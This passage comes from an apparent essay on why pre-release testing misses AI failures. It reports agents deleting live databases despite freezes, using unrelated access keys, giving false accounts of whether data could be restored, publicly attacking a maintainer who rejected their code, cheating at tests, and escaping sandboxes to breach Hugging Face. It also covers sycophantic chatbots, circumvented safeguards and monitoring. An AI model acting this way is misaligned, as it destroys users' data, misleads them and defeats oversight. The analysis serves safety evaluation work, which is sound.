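Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One missed command would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine if it hadn't timed out.

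By 20 July the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had noticed no serious circumvention. The company also says, without giving figures, that better results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use. This is encouraging, because the model could have learned only to pass those tests. But OpenAI could not have run them before anyone used the model, because the incidents had not yet happened.

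### Two deleted databases

People outside AI companies have given agents access to systems their businesses depend on. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, whose software lets people build apps by describing what they want. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. Afterwards, the agent told him he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself.

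The agent broke an explicit instruction and gave a false account of whether the data was recoverable. It also said that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, but o3's invented stories about its own actions are a good reason not to rely on such explanations. The agent's permissions were a separate problem, because it could write to the database of real records while it was still helping to develop the app, and the freeze evidently did not lock anything. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said this "should never be possible", and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically.

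A fairly short test could have shown the disobedience. Testers would set up a copy of an app with invented records, declare a freeze, make some queries return nothing, and then check whether the agent had changed the database. They would also ask the agent whether the data could be restored, and check its answer. Even if the agent broke the freeze only once in 100 runs, a few hundred runs would probably show it. Replit could have found the permissions problem without running the agent, by checking which databases the agent could write to.

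The second deletion came nine months later, with a much newer model. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database and the backups stored with it on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post quoted by PC Gamer that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate system for trying out changes, when it ran into a login problem. By his account, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an unrelated access key that allowed the deletion and deleted the volume with one command.

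According to Information Age, PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Crane complained that both these rules and Cursor's own safeguards had failed. The agent told him that it hadn't checked what the command would do. So the agent guessed, used a key that nobody had given it for the task, and took a drastic step without asking.

Crane nevertheless put more of the blame on the systems around the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The key gave access to everything in the account, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. Railway gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but carried out deletions made through its API immediately. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that Railway had built most of its protections into the parts of the product that people click through,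 whereas agents tend to use the API.

Railway already knew that deletions through its API were immediate and permanent. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, after another customer had lost a volume, an employee said so in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. That was a warning whether a person or an agent had caused the loss. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) announced that people could also undo API deletions for 48 hours. PocketOS got its data back, according to Tom's Hardware.

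Anthropic or Cursor could have tested for this behaviour by giving an agent a routine task, a login that fails and a powerful key in an unrelated file, then counting how often it used the key. Even a low rate means some lost databases when many people use the agent. Railway could have run a more useful test without AI, by checking what someone with one customer's key could destroy in a single command. More weeks of testing Claude would not have shown how another company's API handled deletions.

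### Counting incidents

Cases like these become well known because the loss was dramatic and the victim wrote about it. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tried to count the less famous ones as well. For *Scheming in the wild*, they searched the social network X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words suggesting deception or alarm. The posts also had to include an image or a link to a conversation, so that there was evidence to examine.

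| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap AI model thought might describe misbehaviour | 183,420 |
| Posts whose evidence Claude Opus 4.6 scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers don't share, but their count also includes related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. About three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored 5, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the source was somewhat doubtful. Two experts rated 52 posts to check Claude's scoring. Claude's scores agreed with their joint verdict at least as well as the experts agreed with each other, but 52 posts is a small check on a search that covered millions.

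Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Its owner later shared its instructions, which did not ask it to do anything like this. The agent could post the accusations because it was able to publish without anyone's approval. To catch this behaviour, testers would have had to reject the agent's work and then leave it running with somewhere to publish, but an ordinary coding test ends when the agent hands in its code.

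Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, so more talk about misbehaving AI doesn't explain the whole increase. But nobody knows how many agent sessions took place. If people ran five times as many sessions in March as in October, the rate per session hardly changed. Several popular agents came out during those months, including OpenClaw, which is free, so use quite likely rose a lot.

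The count is biased in both directions. Many programmers can't publish what happens at work, and people who don't know much about software may not recognise misbehaviour. Users of X are more likely than most people to work in technology. But some screenshots may be fake or exaggerated, and an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood a request. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say this makes the more severe harms hard to attribute to scheming. Most of the harms they found were limited or easy to reverse.

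The project has continued, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) puts its count for July 2026 at over 300 incidents, nearly double June's. June therefore had fewer incidents than the last month of the original study. Unless the method changed in between, the monthly counts vary too much to project a steady rise from two of them.

Developers can also use the collection as a source of test scenarios, by rebuilding any of the 698 situations and trying the next model in it. Some of these situations would be hard to invent. For example, one agent that had lost access to a chat service took over another agent's account and kept posting.

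### Simulated tools

Developers can look for each kind of accident before it happens by replaying old agent sessions with a new model, much as OpenAI replays chats. This is harder with agents because they act on things outside the conversation. Running the new model on live systems can cause the damage the test was supposed to predict, but if the tools are simulated and return unrealistic results, the agent's next steps will be unrealistic too.

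Williams and colleagues got round this by having a second language model play the part of the tools. They took about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 redo the last turn of each. When GPT-5.5 ran a command, the simulator wrote what the computer would have replied. The researchers gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that an identical command could get an identical result, including any temporary fault;
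- a copy of the project's code as it stood at the time, on which it could really run commands that needed no outside connection;
- a searchable collection of commands and replies from other sessions;
- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

Another model judged how realistic the simulations were. It was given the start of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to choose the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated ending 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help, and 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help.

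Realistic tests are useful only if models misbehave in them much as they do in real use. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). The replays also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

The original session helps less when the new model acts quite differently from the old one. This is a serious limit because the long-running model caused trouble by continuing where its predecessors had stopped. A simulator also can't reproduce an undiscovered weakness in a real server. It might show an agent looking for a way out of its sandbox, but it can't show whether one exists. As with chats, very rare accidents are unlikely to appear in the sample.

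### What OpenAI knew about GPT-5.6

OpenAI used this method on GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results in the model's system card. A monitor graded each simulated session for severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off monitoring. Level 4 covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's intentions. The monitor has never reported a level 4 action outside artificial tests.

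The simulation indicated that Sol would take level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. The rates remained low in absolute terms. The simulations were somewhat less realistic than in the earlier study, and the judge picked the simulated ending 42% of the time. Some of the replayed sessions came from staff who were already using a nearly finished version of Sol, so the result was not purely a forecast.

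In one real case the monitor reported, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost. In another session, a job couldn't read its files, so Sol searched for stored login details and copied them to a different machine to get the job running. This closely resembles what happened at PocketOS with another company's model.

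A conventional evaluation gave a similar result. OpenAI adds simulated user changes to a project and checks whether the agent overwrites them while doing its task. Sol scored 0.83 out of 1, which OpenAI calls slightly lower than GPT-5.5's 0.88. But if the score is the share of tasks without an overwrite, the failure rate rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths. GPT-5.5 had extra instructions to be careful, both in such tests and in use, whereas OpenAI trained Sol to avoid overwriting changes without those instructions.

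Testing before release largely worked for Sol, because it revealed the fault and people recognised it. OpenAI published the findings and advised users to supervise the model's work, especially on long tasks. More testing might have given a better estimate of how often the fault occurred, but the company had already decided that it could release a model with this fault.

### The case for staged release

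OpenAI concludes from its long-running model that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, and that developers should therefore release models in stages. A small group uses the model first, with close monitoring and a way to stop it. The company fixes any serious problems before widening access. Staged release is the only kind of test in which an agent has real permissions and works on real data for as long as real jobs last.

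Part of the argument is that a small trial can expose a rare failure before it harms many people. Suppose an agent destroys something important in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. If 500 people each run 20 sessions, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will see it happen, and the expected number of losses is one. If the developer instead releases the agent to everyone and people run a million sessions on the first day, about 100 sessions will end in a loss before the developer can react.

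The first group has to resemble later users, though, or it will miss their problems. OpenAI cautions that results from its own staff indicate risk inside the company but don't directly measure what will happen outside it. Its engineers have colleagues who can restore a machine, which a small car rental business may not have. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5.6* that the model reached the public over several weeks, and that at first only users the White House had approved could try it. Such a group is unlikely to include many amateurs who keep their backups on the same volume as their data.

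A staged release also depends on somebody watching. Without monitoring and a rule for stopping, the first stage is just a smaller release.

### People who never agreed to be part of a test

An employee who tries a new agent can accept the risk to their own files. Shambaugh had not agreed to take part in an experiment before an agent publicly attacked him, and neither had the car rental companies that relied on PocketOS. Starting with a small group of users reduces the number of outsiders exposed to these risks, but it still doesn't let those outsiders choose whether to take part.

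Keeping a model inside the company does not always protect outsiders either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that most of the activity came from a research model the company never meant to release. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found flaws in a shared server that let them leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then searched other companies' computers for the answers to their test. At Hugging Face, they ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

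Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted by Scientific American, objects to calling the agents rogue, because they were doing the task they had been given, but cheating at it. Developers had known about the tendency to cheat at least since o3 tampered with its scoring. The test also gave the agents a strong reason to cheat, since 198 of its 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

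A longer test would have made things worse. The agents regained internet access by 8 July. Before OpenAI's security alert on 19 July, they moved from searching for answers to breaking into Hugging Face and then into one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings in late May, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the shared server failed in early July, the leaders who handled the outage didn't know how significant those signs were, and the tests resumed once staff had rebuilt the server. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. More testing time could not have fixed that failure, because the team had already noticed the behaviour but the report didn't reach the people who could stop the tests.

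OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards in its public products, partly because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. In a test that it built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make attempts to break into infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour, and Hugging Face faced a more dangerous version of the models than any customer did. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the chain of thought in every test where a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

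This problem also occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine hacking evaluation on 28 July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given them open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Outside testers who ask for models without safeguards therefore take on some of the same responsibility as the developer.

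Testing less is not clearly the answer, since an untested agent would cause its first accident among the public. After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and argued that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). People harmed by a test they did not agree to should at least be told about it, but this does not always happen. Jeremy Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reports that other OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it.

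A developer can expand an agent's permissions in stages, as well as its number of users. The agent might start with permission only to read, then get permission to make changes that people can undo, and need a person's approval for anything permanent. Railway's 48-hour delay lets people undo deletions that would otherwise be permanent. No such delay exists for information an agent has made public. OpenAI quickly withdrew the long-running model's entry in the NanoGPT speedrun, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

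## Long conversations and patterns visible only across many users

People use the phrase "failure at scale" for three things. A rare event, such as one dangerous answer in 100,000 conversations, takes many trials to find. A gradual effect builds up over a long conversation or weeks of use, and each reply may look acceptable. An aggregate shift is a small change in how a model writes that nobody would object to in one reply and can be seen only by comparing a great many. Running more short trials helps find rare events, but it can't reveal a gradual effect, and it reveals an aggregate shift only if somebody makes the right comparison.

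### Bing Chat's long sessions

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of people access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days it had alarmed some of them. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts that the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its real name was Sydney, that it loved him and that he was not happily married.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two explanations. In very long sessions, the model could lose track of which question it was answering. It also tended to match the user's tone, so a user who grew hostile could get hostile replies, which might well provoke more hostility. The problem was not visible in the overall ratings, since 71% of those for Bing's AI answers were thumbs up.

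Microsoft then limited people to 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, it wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, its second post under that title. A few days later it raised the limits to 6 and 60, and explained in a third post, *The new Bing and Edge*, that such long sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, told Roose that these things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

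Scott's claim is hard to accept when it comes to session length, because a tester can ask a chatbot 15 questions in an hour, and a program can do it thousands of times overnight. Microsoft's testers would have needed a reason to try long sessions, though. Some people talked to the search engine's chatbot for two hours for entertainment, a use the company admitted it had not fully foreseen.

Microsoft also had an earlier warning from its tests of Sydney, a chat feature built on earlier models, which began in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had become rude after being compared with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen. Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, notes that this was a week before ChatGPT came out.

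Another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'*). The support agent on the forum wasn't sure what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, later said that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

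Mollman could not confirm that the replies Gupta posted were genuine, and the February version used a newer model. But if the posts are accurate, the behaviour had already appeared during the trial and nobody responsible was reading the complaints, so a longer trial would only have produced more of them.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

ChatGPT had a more serious version of the same problem. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published that August after reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

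In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or long conversations may weaken the safeguards against them, but the logs are not enough to tell which. Because the participants were volunteers who had reported harm, their logs can't be used to estimate how often this happens to other users.

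An experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation length. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 people's logs and had newer models write the replies. An AI judge then checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

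One possible reason is that the model was copying bad replies already in the transcript. The researchers controlled for this statistically, and the rate of delusional replies still rose by about 4 percentage points for every extra 100 messages, so length itself seems to matter. The measurement is rough because the judge's method had agreed with human verdicts in only 77.9% of cases. Part of the rise may also come from comparing somewhat different conversations, since only excerpts from late in a conversation had 350 earlier messages to add.

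*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) observes that most safety tests still use single messages or short chats. Its own tests, designed to show how boundaries give way over time, stopped at 20 rounds. Testing longer conversations doesn't take months, because a computer can send a model hundreds of stored messages in one request. Outsiders mainly lack long conversations to test with. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues did not publish their longer conversations because they couldn't reliably remove identifying details from them.

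By October 2025, OpenAI had built a set of difficult long conversations based on real situations, and it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. OpenAI has plenty of material for such tests and could have built the set before it released GPT-5 in August. The work was still unfinished in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes for cases where risk emerges over time.

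### How many users show signs of crisis

The October figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which also estimates, in overlapping categories, how many people show signs of serious distress in a given week.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 |
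| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 |

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change estimates of such low rates. If a detector flags 7 users in 10,000 but 5 of those 7 are healthy, it has correctly identified only 2 users in 10,000.

The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and OpenAI had no comparison group of people who didn't use one. A developer can't learn before release how many users will be in crisis, but it can test how a new model answers them.

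On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and the October version 92%. For emotional reliance, where someone depends on the chatbot at the expense of other people or their own wellbeing, the score rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong and had trained the new version towards the same standards, so these scores don't show how often either version behaved well in ordinary use. Still, testing the August version on a few dozen of these conversations before release would have been enough to reveal a score as low as 27%. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models.

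### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Use that looks unremarkable in any one conversation can also cause harm if it slowly replaces time with other people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested this in a randomised trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three topic conditions (personal, impersonal or free choice), making nine groups of about 109 people.

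By the end, participants were on average less lonely and saw less of other people, but both changes were tiny (regression coefficients of −0.02). Without a group that used no chatbot, the researchers couldn't rule out other causes, such as the holidays. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after accounting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to continue past the five minutes, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to ChatGPT more.

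The two voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text at the same amount of use, but this advantage faded among heavy users. A short trial with light use could therefore have made voice look safer than it is for heavy users.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report that 2,539 people joined the trial and 981 completed it. The 61% who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The researchers also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Most rarely showed emotional signs such as seeking support or expressing affection. Most also changed little over that time, but a small group changed noticeably, some towards more emotional use and some towards less. For a few people, more than half of all conversations contained emotional signs, which an average over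 all users would hide.

### Later trials

A larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), gives better evidence about what repeated use adds. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship with the user. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

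In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Over the sessions, people became sadder about ending the conversations, particularly in the last week, and their sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that the warmer versions produced this pattern in one extra person out of every 23. Four weeks with a warm chatbot also made people more eager to seek AI companionship in future, but a single conversation did not. The four weeks had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

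These results suggest that people do tire of a warm chatbot, which qualifies the earlier evidence that they don't tire of a flattering one within three weeks, though warmth and flattery are different. But the warmer versions were still ahead after twenty sessions, so a month-long A/B test would have had the same winner by a smaller margin. The warning signs were in the answers to questions about sadness and attachment, which ordinary A/B tests don't include.

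Companion apps may be less habit-forming than critics fear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week trial in which some people chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, and others played games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial of this kind with 183 people. It reports that researchers followed up four weeks after the trial ended and found that word games had been more habit-forming than the companion app.

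### What four weeks can and cannot show

A four-week trial can show effects that begin quickly and grow steadily, such as fading novelty and early attachment. It can also show what causes them, as long as the researchers assign each participant a version. It can catch cases where a first impression is misleading.

Longer testing before release is much weaker at catching effects that depend on people changing their habits. Someone may start by asking a chatbot about homework, then about a quarrel, and a year later call it instead of a friend. The MIT trial set a daily minimum and gave most participants a topic, so it partly fixed the habits that might otherwise have changed. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that four weeks may be too short for people to adapt. Their participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, about two and a half hours over the whole trial, while the people in the delusion logs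 had exchanged about 20,600 messages each.

The trial was also too small to detect the worst outcomes. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a group of 981 participants would include fewer than one such person on average. Recruiting people who are already vulnerable would produce more cases, but it would be hard to justify exposing them to a chatbot that might make them worse.

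Developers may not need to repeat a month-long trial for every model, which would be impractical when companies release models a month or two apart. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, about 0.5 on a scale where 1 was their warmest version. They then used 100 test prompts to measure the warmth of 100 released models, and the median model from 2025 scored 0.28. Once a long trial has established which levels of warmth are risky, a developer could measure a new model's level in an afternoon. This assumes that equally warm models affect people in the same way, but the trial used only one model.

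### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the most fully explained aggregate shift, in which the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was too familiar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find these increases especially alarming.

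Staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of goblins with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. This time OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, a style users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy replies as in others.

The cause was a reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. Training applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but as the words became more common with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions.

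Training on the model's own writing may have made this worse. Developers often take answers that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use them as examples for further training. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next round of training makes the model mention goblins more often, which puts more of them in later examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the training examples for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

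OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. Staff noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they tried it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company added an instruction not to mention them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction's exception for creatures that are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the question.

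### Comparing word counts before release

Counting words would very probably have revealed the habit before GPT-5.1's release. A developer would give the old and new versions the same requests, count how often each word appears in the replies, and list the words whose use changed most.

Suppose the old version used "goblin" in 1 of every 10,000 replies and the new one in 2.75. With 100,000 replies from each, the counts would be about 10 and 28. That difference would look convincing if testers had checked only that word, but if they compared 50,000 words, they would find dozens of differences that large by chance. With a million replies from each, the counts would be about 100 and 275, a difference that chance couldn't plausibly explain.

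Testing each personality separately would take far fewer replies. If 1 reply in 10,000 contains a goblin overall, and the Nerdy personality accounts for two-thirds of those replies, about 1 Nerdy reply in 375 contains one. A sample of 10,000 Nerdy replies would then include about 27 with goblins, and a sample of 10,000 other replies would probably include none.

OpenAI doesn't say why nobody made this comparison, but its account suggests some reasons. No evaluation score fell, and a single goblin in an answer is harmless or even charming. A new model also changes the frequency of thousands of words for good reasons, so somebody would have had to pick this one out of a long list of differences.

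Finding it would probably not have delayed GPT-5.1, since OpenAI saw the 175% rise that November and did not pursue it. But if the discovery had led staff to the faulty reward, they could have removed that reward before GPT-5.5 started training. A few more weeks of testing GPT-5.5 would have come too late, because the model already had the habit. The same process could spread a more important habit, such as a slight tendency to agree with the user. OpenAI says the investigation left it with new tools for tracing behaviour to its source.

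### Feedback between users and models

Mentions of goblins spread because one model's output became part of the next model's training data. Users can also be part of such a loop, as when OpenAI used their thumbs-up ratings to train the flattering version of GPT-4o.

If a chatbot has memory, the loop can continue from one conversation to the next. A chatbot that remembers a user's conspiracy theory can bring it up again, and the user may take this as support. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. In the British trial, however, giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, so memory may matter mainly for a few people.

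Replaying old conversations misses these loops because the person never reacts to the new model's replies. If h is a conversation so far, f(h) is the new model's chance of a bad reply at that point, and P(h) is how often conversations reach that point, then:

replay estimate = Σ P_old(h) × f(h)

rate in real use = Σ P_new(h) × f(h)

Suppose a new model gives a bad reply 1% of the time in calm conversations and 20% of the time once a user has become delusional. If users became delusional in 2% of conversations with the old model, a replay of all the old conversations predicts a failure rate of about 1.4%. But if the new model encourages people more and users become delusional in 10% of its conversations, the real rate is 2.9%.

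Tests can also overstate how often a model will misbehave in use. *DelusionEval* placed GPT-5.4 in conversations begun mostly with GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4 gave delusional replies 15.6% of the time. If a model calms people down earlier, its own conversations would seldom reach that point.

OpenAI's check on its replays found that using old conversations caused fairly modest errors, but it measured real use only in the second and third weeks after GPT-5.4's release, when people had had little time to change how they used the model. Developers can partly account for such changes by having another model play the user and respond to each new reply. This captures how the user and the model influence each other within a conversation, although the simulated user's reactions are only a guess at what a troubled person would do.

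New uses are even harder to foresee. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. No test before a release lasts long enough to show a change that takes a year, but a developer can see it in its records of what people ask.

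## Changes made after the tests were run

People's use of a chatbot changes after its release, and so does the chatbot. A released product combines a trained model with other parts that the developer can alter in minutes, without any new training:

- the system prompt;
- tools such as web search, and whatever they return;
- memory, meaning what the product keeps from earlier messages and conversations;
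- filters that block some requests or answers;
- settings, such as how long the model reasons before answering;
- serving software, which sends each request to a server and picks each word of the answer.

A test result applies to one combination of these parts. If each of the six had just two versions, there would be 64 combinations, and a developer might have tested one or two. Pre-release testing misses failures caused by later changes because the flaw isn't present yet, so the first of the four conditions isn't met.

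### Grok's altered instructions

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who tag it on the social network X. On Wednesday 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. Platformer describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of the controversy.

xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever did it got round the company's review process for prompt changes, according to the statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). Users noticed the odd replies on Wednesday afternoon, and by Thursday morning Grok was answering differently, as NBC DFW (2025) reports. The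 change was therefore live for at least several hours and at most a little over a day.

xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). This time it promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring. Tests can't catch a change that nobody submits for testing, so the useful remedy is a technical lock that stops one employee from publishing a new prompt alone.

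In the second and worse failure, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. the night before, which added old, discarded instructions to the bot's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI tested the instructions separately and found the lines it considered responsible, which were instructions not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human.

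xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress in a letter obtained by Jewish Insider that the company runs extensive evaluations before any update and that the bug "deviated sharply" from its usual processes. She did not say whether the update had skipped the tests or passed them. xAI later checked the repaired bot on simulations of the posts that had triggered the failure. Testing the update on a few hundred ordinary X posts before release would have taken very little time and would probably have exposed such a blatant failure.

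Lim also wrote that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. The lawmakers had asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected something in the model itself. Their question was reasonable, because a few lines about tone and candour shouldn't be enough to make a chatbot praise Hitler. Testers could have looked for this weakness before release by trying the model with many different system prompts, including careless ones, which would have made the testing more varied but not necessarily longer.

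xAI's explanation may also be incomplete. PolitiFact reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had changed Grok's published prompt as well, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The old instructions may have done the damage alone or in combination with the new ones.

A product's behaviour can change even when its developer changes nothing. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes found the "MechaHitler" meme, according to the xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). The same search in June would have returned different results. xAI edited the prompt again to address this.

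### Faults in the software that runs Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and aims for equally good answers from each. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some answers worse in August and early September of that year.

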